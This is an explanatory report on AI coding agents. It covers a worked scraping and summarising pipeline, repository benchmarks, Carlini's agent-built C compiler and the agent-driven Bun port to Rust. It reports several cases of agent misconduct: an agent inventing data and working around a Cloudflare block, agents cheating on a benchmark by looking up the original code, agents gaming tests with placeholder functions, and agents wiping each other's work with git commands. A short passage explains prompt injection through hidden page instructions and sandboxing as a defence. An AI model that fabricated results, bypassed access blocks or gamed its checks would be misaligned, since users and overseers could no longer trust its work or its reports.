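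They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that a team derives from C. Then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality means that a summary of a bug report cannot contain more information about the bug than the report does. Splitting the reasoning among agents can therefore lose information but cannot add any, provided the single agent makes full use of what it sees.

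Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when models overlook details in a long context, as real models often do. The inequality also covers only messages made from C. A helper that runs a test or opens a new file adds information that C did not contain, and coding agents spend much of their work doing this. The experiment had no such tools, so it explains gains in reasoning better than gains in software work. The token limits were imprecise for the Gemini models, because a single call tended to stop reasoning well before its limit.

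Using more tokens does not by itself improve results. Hydra Reviewer used 29 times as many tokens as the single-agent system it was compared with and wrote worse review comments. Having an agent revise its own software design cost four times as much as having it write one draft, and the revised design scored no higher.

Anthropic's report contains the clearest test of separate contexts. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong choice, but each agent also had private facts that together pointed to the right one. Claude Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent that received all the facts was right nearly every time. Since each group collectively had the same facts, its lower accuracy came from dividing them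 among agents that failed to share them or act on them.

Khatua and colleagues found a similar loss for code in CooperBench, where one agent assigned both features did better than two agents assigned one each. Separate contexts probably help when a job requires more reading than one context window can hold, but none of these experiments tests that directly.

The software design study is the best evidence for independent checking. A reviewer that used the same model as the writer did not improve the score, while a reviewer from a different model family raised it by 0.11 points, and all three judges gave higher scores. Using the different family also cost less, so extra spending cannot explain the improvement. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices and presumably the same mistakes. For example, in an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch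 the same name.

Parallel work saves time on tasks that split easily, but most of these studies compare scores instead of finishing times. Anthropic came closest to separating the effects of parallel work and cooperation when it had two groups of agents work in parallel to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents in the first group worked independently, each searching an assigned part of the code. The 45 agents in the second group shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings.

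With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group therefore found about three times as many flaws per token. However, the independent agents were limited to the core code, and roughly half of the group's finds were outside it. Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient within the core code. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from being free to search wherever flaws were easiest to find, and a single agent could have that freedom too. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so running both would have uncovered far more than the independent search alone.

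For large programs, it would matter most to compare a group of agents with a single agent that has the same budget and as much time as it needs, but that comparison is still missing. Cursor's SQLite experiment only compared an old group of agents with a new one.

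## A worked pipeline for web scraping, project frameworks and tone

Experiments that compare agents usually test one kind of work at a time, but a real service combines several kinds. This section uses an invented service to show how they fit together. Every morning, the service collects public notices, such as road closures, from 200 web pages, 20 from each of ten town councils. It stores each notice as a record with eight fields: council, reference number, title, place, publication date, start date, deadline for objections and full text. It then publishes a short summary of each notice in a plain, friendly tone.

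| Stage | Input | Agent | Output | Check | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | 200 pages and a list of eight fields | Writes an extraction program for each council | 200 records | Code tests each field, and a person compares a sample with the pages | A council changes its layout and a field is empty or wrong |
| Framework | A written specification | Designs and builds the application | Modules, interfaces, dependencies and tests | The test suite | Two modules make different assumptions about the same data |
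| Tone | A record and a style guide | Drafts a summary and revises it after scoring | A summary | Code compares dates and names with the record, and a model scores the tone | The summary reads well but omits a condition |

An agent builds the framework once, but scraping and summarising run every day. *GenAI-NewsScraper* (Bergamini, 2025) describes a similar student prototype that collects news articles, summarises them and sends out newsletters and podcasts. Running it cost about $0.85 a day for one user, of which $0.70 went on scraping and content that additional users could share.

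### Reading every page or writing a program

A model can read each page and return the eight fields itself, or it can write a program that extracts them from every page with the same layout. Reading uses many tokens because HTML, the code behind a web page, is full of menus, scripts and styling. The pages in SWDE, a collection of about 124,000 pages for testing extraction, average 19,700 tokens. At that length, a model would use nearly 4 million tokens every morning to read all 200 notices, while a working extraction program would use none.

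*Co-Scraper* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a small model can write such a program from three sample pages of a site. Ordinary software first removes scripts, styling and invisible elements, then cuts the rest of each page into numbered blocks. The model lists the blocks that matter for the requested fields, which shortens the average page to 700 tokens. It then works out an XPath (an address such as "the text of the main heading") for each field. It prefers addresses that use unique or descriptive labels, and otherwise looks for a position relative to some stable part of the page. Finally, it combines these addresses into a program that can also handle missing elements. The whole process took 13 to 18 seconds, compared with 107 to 238 seconds for AutoScraper, an earlier system.

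The ten councils would need ten programs, based on 30 sample pages. If each of the 200 pages came from a different site, the service would need 200 programs, and they would save tokens only after several days of use.

Wang and colleagues tested their programs on about 21,000 pages from sites not in the training data. They report results for university sites separately because the model had not trained on any.

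| Model and sites | Fields exactly right | Pages with every field right |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Scraper, university sites | 89.54% | 66.99% |
| Co-Scraper, other sites | 90.39% | 70.73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, university sites | 89.68% | 69.20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, other sites | 92.63% | 77.86% |

These are good results for a model with 8 billion weights, which a company can run on its own hardware. But SWDE dates from 2011, and many websites have since started to load their content with JavaScript. The test also used a fixed collection of pages, so it cannot show how long a program keeps working on a live site.

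*Beyond BeautifulSoup* (Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang, 2026) compared model-written scripts with agents that browse by themselves, on 35 sites with different levels of protection. The paper notes that scripts may be simpler and faster for static sites, whose content is already in the HTML. Council notices are often published on static sites.

### When pages change, mislead or refuse

Wang and colleagues point out that older extraction programs stopped working when a site added an element or renamed a label. A program written by an agent can fail in the same way. If a council renames the label for its deadlines and the program finds nothing, a simple check will detect the empty field. A worse failure is when the program picks up the publication date instead, because the record then looks normal. The validator, the code that checks the records, should therefore test how fields relate to each other,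 such as whether the deadline is later than the publication date. It should also compare each council's records with those from earlier days. If all 20 records suddenly lack a deadline, an agent can write a new program from three current pages.

A model that reads every page handles a new layout better, but it may invent a value for a missing field. Coding agents can also invent data. TechTarget describes a test in which Cursor's Composer 1 built a chart of football statistics. The writer asked it to add the players' pass completion rates, which the data source did not offer. The agent put made-up numbers directly into the code, and the writer found them only by reading the code.

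The notice service can reduce this risk by allowing "not stated" as an answer and requiring an exact quotation from the page for every other value. Ordinary code can then confirm that the quotation is on the page. This check catches invented values but not real values taken from the wrong part of the page.

The same test shows how an agent may respond when a site refuses access. The writer agreed to let the agent scrape the missing statistics from a website, but Cloudflare, which protects sites from unwanted traffic, blocked it. The agent immediately began reworking the scraper to deal with the block. When that failed, it asked to access the site through the writer's own browser.

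An agent may be able to reach pages that it isn't allowed to visit. Many sites have a file called robots.txt that lists the parts automated programs should not visit, and the terms of use may add conditions. It is safest to enforce these rules in the code that downloads pages rather than in a prompt, provided that agents have no other way to reach the web.

The download code can also enforce a rate limit so the service does not overload a site. At one request every five seconds, downloading 20 pages from one council takes less than two minutes, and the service can visit all ten councils at the same time. More agents could speed this up only by breaking the limit. If a site blocks the service, the code should stop and alert a person, who can ask the council for permission or a data feed.

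Some pages contain instructions aimed at the model, a trick known as prompt injection. For example, a page might include an invisible instruction to mark every other notice as cancelled. This can work because the model receives the page and its real instructions as one text. A finished extraction program copies such an instruction without acting on it. The danger arises when an agent reads the sample pages and when a model summarises the notice.

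Wang and colleagues remove invisible elements to save tokens, which would also remove some of these instructions, but others are in plain view. Limiting what a successful attack could do helps more. The model that writes summaries needs no tools. The agent that writes extraction programs has to run code, so it should work in a sandbox without passwords or internet access.

### How many records are correct

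Suppose the extraction programs get each field right 97% of the time. A record is fully correct only if all eight fields are:

0.97^8 ≈ 0.784

200 × 0.784 ≈ 157 records

The other 43 records each contain at least one mistake. A validator that catches 80% of faulty records finds about 34 of them and misses about nine. Even if people repair every record it flags, roughly one in 22 published notices is still wrong.

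The calculation assumes that errors in different fields are independent. On average, 3% of the 1,600 fields, or 48, are wrong. If each error were in a different record, 152 records would be correct, and if the errors filled six records completely, 194 would be. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that independence is a reasonable approximation within a page. Their university pages have four fields, each right 89.54% of the time, so if errors were independent, 64% of pages would be fully correct. The actual figure was 67%.

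Mistakes in different records are much less likely to be independent. All 20 notices from a council go through the same program, so one wrong address can spoil them all. A validator that misses the mistake once will probably miss it 20 times, so the service might publish no faulty records on most days and 20 or more on a bad day. For the same reason, a person who checks 20 records should take two from each council instead of choosing at random.

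97% accuracy may also be optimistic. At the 90.39% in the table, only about 89 of the 200 records would be fully correct, and the same validator would miss about 22 of the faulty ones.

### From a specification to a framework

A project framework is the basic structure of a program, made up of its modules, interfaces, dependencies and test set-up. Suppose the specification says that the service must store each notice once, list notices by town and publish a summary only after it passes the checks. An agent might divide this into five modules to download pages, extract fields, store records, write summaries and publish them. It then chooses dependencies, such as libraries for reading HTML and using a database, and turns the requirements into tests. One test could save the same notice twice and check that the database contains only one record.

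The modules also need an interface, which is an agreement on what they pass to each other. Here it is the record itself:

```python
@dataclass
class Notice:
    council: str
    reference: str
    title: str
    place: str
    published: date
    starts: date
    deadline: date    # mistake: some notices have no deadline
    text: str
```

Every notice the agent looks at has a deadline, so it makes the deadline field compulsory. A week later, the database rejects a notice that doesn't have one. Another agent, asked to fix the error, enters the start date as the deadline. The error disappears, but the published summary now gives a deadline for objections that the council never set.

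The correction would have taken one line on the first day. By now the extractor, the database, the website and the tests are all built on the assumption that every notice has a deadline, and some of the stored records are false.

Research on larger programs describes the same problem. *CodeTeam* (2026) reports that planning mistakes, such as missing modules or inconsistent interfaces, often carry over into later code. Undoing the original mistake may not fix the code that followed. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) describes a case where a later change inherits a faulty date calculation and reports that March has 30 days. Reverting the earlier change would leave the later one wrong.

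*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents cope with their own earlier decisions, using 36 problems whose requirements grow in stages. In one, agents build a tool that searches Python code and later have to make it support other languages, so an agent that built the tool around Python has to rewrite much of it. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, got all the new features working in 28.1% of the stages. When the tests from earlier stages also had to pass, its success rate fell to 14.8%, because something from an earlier stage was often still wrong or had stopped working. Asking agents for cleaner code improved the first version, but the code then deteriorated just as fast.

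A more detailed specification can prevent some of these mistakes, but the added detail can also hurt an agent's performance. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which agents' test pass rate fell by an average of 27 percentage points as tasks added more structural rules, such as required layers. It also cites evidence that an architecture document helps a model follow the intended design. For the notice service, it seems sensible to specify the record format and a few important rules, and let the agent decide the rest.

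### Can agents build whole repositories?

Several benchmarks test this by giving an agent an empty folder and comparing the result with an existing program. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) uses 104 Python libraries. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 programs, from small command-line tools to SQLite. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 17 projects in six programming languages.

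| Benchmark | What the agent receives | Best result at publication |
|---|---|---|
| *NL2Repo-Bench*, December 2025 | A requirements document of about 18,800 tokens | 40.2% of tests passed on average |
| *ProgramBench*, May 2026 | A working program and its manual, but no source code | No program passed every test |
| *Zero2Repo*, October 2026 | A requirements document and a fixed interface | 15 of 17 projects passed every test |

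The documents in *NL2Repo-Bench* are much more precise than most real requests. They describe the project, list the required packages and folders, and explain each function that the tests use, sometimes with examples. Even so, no model in 2025 completely reproduced more than five of the 104 libraries. Many programs failed because their modules could not import each other or because a function's inputs did not match those used in the tests. Others were unfinished. In 84.5% of the tasks, GPT-5 did not declare its work complete, often because it stopped to wait for the user to answer.

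Scores have risen quickly since then. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026) lists 75.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark. Differences in the harness may account for part of the increase.

On *Zero2Repo*, GPT-6 Astra completed 15 projects in OpenAI's Codex harness but only 12 in OpenCode. The 17 attempts in Codex took an average of 15 minutes and cost less than $5 each. The two that failed passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320.

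Weaker models often did not get that far. Across all 18 combinations of model and harness, 172 of 306 attempts failed, and 51 of these never received a complete test result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or submitted nothing. The benchmark is also small, and each combination attempted each project only once. Eleven of the projects are well known, so the models have very likely seen their code in training.

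*ProgramBench* is harder because the agent has to discover what the program does by trying it out. The best model in May, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs. Models tended to put everything into one file, unlike human developers. When three of the stronger models had internet access, a panel of model judges flagged 20% to 36% of their attempts as cheating, mostly for looking up the original code.

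For *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed specifications for 165 of those 200 programs. Given these specifications, newer models passed up to 92.7% of the tests on average. The clear specifications and the newer models probably both helped, but an average pass rate is also an easier standard than passing every test.

In the same experiment, the tests that agents wrote missed many faults. Egashira and colleagues planted faults in the original programs, each breaking a single requirement, and had agents write test suites from the specifications alone. The best suites, from Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the faults, although 96.1% of their tests were valid. In one program, a command had to accept several files. The faulty version ignored the second file, but a test by GPT-5.6 Sol still passed because it tried only one.

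If one agent writes both the notice service and its tests, passing tests are weak evidence that the service works. A person should write at least the tests for the most serious mistakes, such as a wrong deadline.

### Adjusting the tone

The tone stage begins with a written guide, which might require everyday words, sentences of at most 20 words, a friendly manner and the deadline near the beginning. One model drafts a summary from the record. Ordinary code checks the sentence length and the deadline, and a second model scores the parts that need judgement, quoting the words it marks down. If the summary fails, the first model rewrites it, and the checks run again until it passes or reaches a limit on rounds.

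Suppose a notice must say that Elm Road will be closed from 3 to 7 March to everyone except residents, and that objections are due by 14 February. The first draft contains all of this, but the scoring model rates it as unfriendly. The next version reads: "Elm Road will be closed for a few days in early March. We'd love to hear your thoughts by mid-February." This sounds friendlier, but it omits the exact dates, the exception for residents and the fact that readers can formally object.

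Readers mind this kind of change most. *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026) reports a study in which people generally accepted different words or a different order, but strongly penalised small changes to facts or intent and conclusions that the original did not support. The loop therefore needs a check on meaning separate from the tone score. Code can confirm that every date and name in the summary appears in the record and that the deadline is still there, but it would not detect that the exception for residents is missing.

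*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) suggests a further check. It uses models to rewrite claims, for instance in a more cautious tone, and measures how much a fact-checking model's verdict changes. The notice service could have a model answer the same questions, such as "May residents drive on Elm Road on 5 March?", from the notice and then from the summary, and flag the summary if any answers differ.

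Model judges are biased, and a rewriting loop can exploit their biases without anyone intending it. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) attacks model judges with rewrites that are meant to change an answer's style but not its content. Random variation in the scores can also make rewriting seem to help when it hasn't. Suppose five versions of a summary are equally good, and the judge's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest-scoring version will then appear, on average, about 0.6 points better than it is.

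More rounds can also make the text worse. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) lists common failures of repeated revision, including stagnation and over-engineering. It cites research in which the vague prompt "Are you sure?" made a model less truthful and more overconfident. The risk is lower when objections are specific, revision is limited to two or three rounds, and an earlier version can be kept.

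Repeated rewriting may also make every text sound the same. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) studied how models from three companies rewrite personal stories. The models used longer words and fewer first-person pronouns, and made texts from different sources more alike in style. For example, contractions such as "don't" became rarer in transcripts of speech but slightly more common in formal texts. Instructions to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes by only about a third.

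A consistent tone suits a notice service, so some of this is welcome. It becomes a problem when the summaries of a street party and an emergency closure open with the same cheerful sentence. A judge that scores each summary separately will not detect this, so someone should occasionally read a day's summaries together.

### What each stage costs to check

Extraction is the easiest stage to check, because the right answer is on the page. Code can test all 200 records in seconds, and a person can compare one record with its page in about a minute.

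Tests for the framework also run quickly and can be reused after every change, but somebody has to write good ones first, and they cover only the situations their author thought of. The requirement that every notice have a deadline would have passed every test until a notice without one arrived.

Code can't check tone against a known answer. A person can compare a summary with its notice in about a minute, but each summary needs its own check. Checking all 200 would take more than three hours every day, so the service would probably review only a sample, plus the notices with serious consequences.

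Much of the service doesn't need an agent. Once the extraction programs exist, a plain script can download the pages, extract the fields, run the validator and store the records. If a council offers a data feed, it doesn't need an extraction program. Routine notices could use a template that inserts the road, dates, exceptions and deadline into fixed sentences, as long as the records have a separate field for exceptions. The template avoids invented facts and keeps the tone consistent. Unusual notices could still go to a model.

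The application is small and its modules all depend on the same record, so a single agent could build it. After that, the agent would be needed only when the requirements change or a council redesigns its site.

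## Two large programs built with little supervision

In 2026, agents produced two programs far larger than the notice service, which a single agent could build. They wrote a 100,000-line C compiler and translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language into another. Nicholas Carlini ran the compiler project and Jarred Sumner ran the Bun translation, and each left nearly all the coding to the agents. Both work for Anthropic, which makes the models they used, and most of the details come from their own accounts. But the code of both programs is public, so outsiders have been able to test it.

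### A C compiler from 16 agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, which translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents wrote it in Rust, without internet access or outside libraries. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

The harness was a loop of a few lines that started a Claude Code session with a fixed prompt, waited for it to end and started another. The prompt told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose the next piece and continue until the result was perfect. The loop was written to run forever, but one agent accidentally stopped its own by running a command that killed its shell.

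Each agent worked in a container with its own copy of the repository. There was no planner, and the agents could not message each other. They claimed tasks with lock files such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, as in the six-agent database project described earlier. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim. These locks caused less waiting than the one in Cursor's browser project, probably because each lock covered only one task, and an agent that found a task taken could choose another.

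Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because the agents would aim for whatever passed them. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents make new kinds of mistakes. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to keep such changes out.

He also adapted the tests to the agents' weaknesses. Long output would have filled their context windows, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Agents cannot tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent reran its own random sample, which let it notice when a change broke something. Sixteen independent samples of 10% together cover about 81% of the tests (1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81).

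A few agents had specialised jobs. One merged duplicate code, one made the compiler faster, and one worked on making the compiled programs more efficient. Another criticised the design as a Rust expert would, and one wrote documentation.

### How the agents got past the kernel

While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. Once about 99% of the tests passed, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program. Compiling the kernel was one huge task that did not split up this way. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one would have.

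Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that already compiled the kernel correctly. A new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the files from Claude's compiler were fine. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. If each attempt clears half of the suspect files, ten attempts narrow 1,000 files down to one.

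The agents could now look for different bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and disappeared when GCC compiled either one. Finding these pairs took a further search.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. The agents wrote 140 million tokens, or 1,400 for each line of the finished program. A line of code is roughly ten tokens, so less than 1% of their output ended up in the final program. The rest was reasoning, commands, tests and code that agents later replaced.

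### What the compiler can do

The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6, whose compiler could compile Linux, came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. Carlini does not say whether he also improved the harness in between.

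Opus 4.6 could not finish everything. A PC starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, where the code has to fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this part. The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable when Carlini wrote his account, and his demonstration used GCC's. He tried hard to remove several of the limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

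The programs it produces are also slow. Carlini says they are less efficient than GCC's even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. According to daily.dev's summary, harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) found that SQLite gave correct answers when built with Claude's compiler but ran 737 to 158,000 times slower than when built with GCC. Turning on optimisation in Claude's compiler made no difference to its output. Carlini's main tests checked whether programs worked, and the agents did much better on that than on speed, even though one of them was responsible for efficient output.

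### What outside reviewers found

*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) reviews the code. Lattner, who started LLVM, one of the most widely used compiler projects, calls Claude's compiler a "competent textbook implementation", like something a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He finds nothing new in its design. Some choices seem intended to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem, and he expects the compiler to do badly on code outside its test suite.

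Lattner also doubts that "clean room", Carlini's term for working without internet access, is the right description. A clean-room team normally has not seen the program it is imitating, but the model had learned from GCC and LLVM, and observers have pointed out passages that strongly resemble existing code. Lattner does not object to learning from earlier compilers, as he did himself.

Regehr (2026) tested how well the compiler handles programs outside its own tests. His research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs to expose mistakes in compilers. In an earlier trial by others, Claude's compiler, which scored 99% on its test suites, had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

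Regehr ran YARPGen, shortened each failing program to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex fix the bug. One bug involved numbers too large for the variables meant to hold them. In C, putting 256 into an unsigned 8-bit variable normally leaves 0. But when Claude's compiler worked out in advance which branch of a program would run, it could treat the value as 256 and choose the wrong branch.

After 11 fixes, Regehr ran about 200,000 more programs from each tool and found no mistranslations. When n random tests all pass, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the limit here is roughly 1 in 67,000. That limit applies only to the kinds of C program that the tools generate. Still, Lattner's worry about the test suite seems partly wrong, because a compiler built only to pass its tests would have needed more than 11 small repairs.

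Regehr is impressed by how much the agents built, and says many programmers could not make a compiler this capable in six months. But the bugs were basic, the kind people make when they have not read the C standard carefully. He says the compiler isn't even a useful prototype for specialists who work on production compilers.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and also installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025.

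Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he wanted to get rid of a steady stream of memory bugs. In Zig, Bun's original language, programmers must write code to release each piece of memory once the program no longer needs it. If they forget, the program gradually uses more memory, and if they release memory too early or twice, the program may crash. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects much of the code that would use memory after its release.

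Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner chose a mechanical translation that kept the architecture and changed the behaviour as little as possible, and he left tidying for later. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and about 50 dynamic workflows, which are Claude Code scripts that run many subagents through a plan.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the guide at 600 lines. One rule banned Rust's standard file and network functions, because Bun handles these jobs itself. Agents then worked out how long the memory for each field in every data structure had to last, and recorded the answers in a table. Sumner read the guide and the table before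 the translation began.

He tried the procedure on three files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others compared it with the Zig original and the guide, and a fourth made the corrections.

The full run went wrong after about two minutes. The agents shared a working copy, and one ran `git stash`, which sets aside all uncommitted changes, including other agents' work. Another ran the command that restores them, and a further command discarded uncommitted work. Giving each agent its own worktree would have prevented this but would have filled the disk. Sumner instead had the workflow forbid every Git command except committing a specific file. He also banned compiling and other slow commands. The work then ran smoothly but slowly, so he split it among four worktrees with 16 agents in each.

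At their fastest, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, but none of it worked yet. When the agents could finally compile the code, they got about 16,000 errors. A workflow grouped these by package and file and assigned them to the agents as tasks.

Some agents took "get it to compile" too literally and replaced the contents of faulty functions with placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem disappeared within a few hours.

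Bun's test suite came next. The team had written it in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could check both versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the code on 14 May, 11 days after the start.

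The work up to that point would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, though Willison (2026) points out that the company's staff do not pay for tokens. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed a year, and he says the team would never have spent that long.

### Two reviewers for every change

Sumner calls his method adversarial review. He found that an agent tends to approve its own changes because it knows the reasons behind them, so separate agents review them. The reviewers start with empty context windows, see none of the writer's reasoning, and are told to assume that the code is wrong. They can only report problems, which another agent then fixes.

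In one change, Bun called another library to close a connection. The library closes it a moment later and then releases the connection's memory, but the new Rust code also released that memory automatically, right after the call. The library would have used the released memory and then released it again. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but a reviewer noticed the mistake.

Sumner describes three of many such catches but gives no total, and he did not try the port without reviewers. In the software design study described earlier, a reviewer that used the same model as the writer did not improve the score. Bun's reviewers also used the writer's model, but their task was easier because, unlike reviewers of a new design, they had an original to check against. They could compare the Rust code with a Zig file that showed what it should do.

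### Mistakes that got through

The port introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and then broke. Sumner says the team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A simplified version of one is:

```
assert(add_file());         // Zig: always adds the file
debug_assert!(add_file());  // Rust: released version skips the whole line
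```

Rust's `debug_assert!` is a development check that the compiler removes from the released program. Here, removing the check also removed the step that added the file, so changes to some web pages no longer appeared properly during development. Test versions of Bun still worked. Reviewers comparing two files could easily miss a mistake like this because the lines match.

In another case, an agent used 64 as a temporary value for a size that should have been 2,048, and nobody replaced it. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

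Rust's protection is also incomplete. Programmers can turn off some memory checks in blocks marked `unsafe`, which Bun needs to work with libraries written in C and C++. In July these blocks contained about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines, and 78% of the blocks were a single line long. A mistake in one can damage memory that the rest of the program uses, so the small share of lines understates the risk. But programmers can at least use the marks to see where to look for such mistakes, which they could not do in the Zig code.

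### Did the port make Bun better?

The best evidence concerns memory. When Sumner bundled the same project 2,000 times, the old Bun ended up using 6,745 MB, while the new one levelled off at 609 MB. The team had tried to fix the old version's memory leak in Zig but never merged the change, because without automatic memory release it could not be confident the fix was right.

The Rust version also seems to work well outside the project. Prisma, a database company, found that the old version of Bun's database connections stopped working after a server paused and resumed, so new queries waited forever. One of its engineers told Sumner that the Rust version handled this perfectly. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. According to Sumner, Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux after the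 switch, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change.

Rust contributed less to the improvements in speed and size. Sumner measured gains of 2% to 5% and attributes them to an optimisation that works across programming languages. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, replies that Zig had supported this optimisation for as long as Bun had existed. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's team, so he is not neutral, but he is right that much of the work that made Bun smaller did not require a new language. *Bun 1.4* (2026), the announcement of the first stable Rust version, also reports that Claude Code's typical processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. It attributes the drop to changes in memory management and fewer calls to the operating system, without mentioning Rust.

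### The critics and the later record

Kelley mainly objects that Sumner relied on a test suite that had already failed to catch bugs in the Zig version of Bun. He asks why anyone should trust it with a million lines that no person had fully read. The 19 regressions support his objection. However, the tests only had to show that the new version behaved like the old one, while Rust's compiler checked for many of the memory bugs that tests tend to miss.

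AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as disciplined engineering, citing the guide, the trial and the reviews. Kelley also asks how long the Rust version takes to compile. He can compile the Zig compiler, which is about as large as Bun was before the port, in 16 seconds from scratch and in 90 milliseconds after a small edit. Sumner's account doesn't give compile times for Bun.

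Some critics suspected that the team had altered tests to suit the Rust version, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. Sumner says the team did not skip or delete any tests, but that does not rule out changes to them. Some changes would have been reasonable. For example, one test expected Bun to fail to read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version could read it.

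The stable release took much longer than the translation. Sumner had announced it for 7 July, but it came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Shortly before the release, Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that this was the longest gap between stable versions since 2022. He also counted more than 5,000 open pull requests, and 15,800 commits in a month by Bun's AI account against 790 by Sumner. The port did not cause all of the delay, because version 1.4 also contained many new features. But the figures of 11 days and $165,000 leave out the later security reviews, the regressions and the team's other work before the release.

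*Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed 202 more issues on 4 September, and *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) fixed 166 on 10 October. These totals do not show whether the port caused many bugs, because Bun was already fixing large numbers of old problems.

### What people did

Neither project ran without people. They made most of the decisions about what to build and how to check it:

| | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
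| Choosing the goal | Carlini chose a C compiler able to build Linux | Sumner chose Rust and a mechanical translation |
| Design | Carlini set some requirements and left the details to the agents | The old program supplied the architecture, and Sumner worked out the guide with Claude |
| Tests | Carlini collected existing suites and wrote more | Sumner inherited Bun's suite |
| Watching | Carlini looked for new kinds of mistakes | Sumner read the agents' output on most of the 11 days |
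| Repairing the harness | Comparison with GCC, shorter test output, automatic checks | Git rules, stricter reviewers, limits on memory and processor use |
| Final checks | Carlini tried to remove the remaining faults and published a list of them | Sumner read many files beside the originals and checked that the tests were running |

When agents made a mistake, both men usually changed the instructions or tests to prevent a repeat, and left the agents to correct the code. One new rule could affect thousands of later changes. Writing such a rule still took expertise, since Sumner had to recognise that the placeholders and long comments were signs of trouble.

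### Why these were easier cases than a new product

Both projects started with a precise definition of success. The C language has a written standard, and Bun's old version defined what the new one should do. Each project also had a working program that could supply the right answer for almost any input, so Regehr could check about 200,000 programs in a night. A person who took one minute to judge each result would have needed about 20 months of full-time work.

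The tests also helped divide the work, because thousands of separate failures can keep many agents busy. When the compiler project ran out of separate failures, it stalled until Carlini found a way to create more. The models had also seen a lot of relevant code in training, and the port required few new design decisions.

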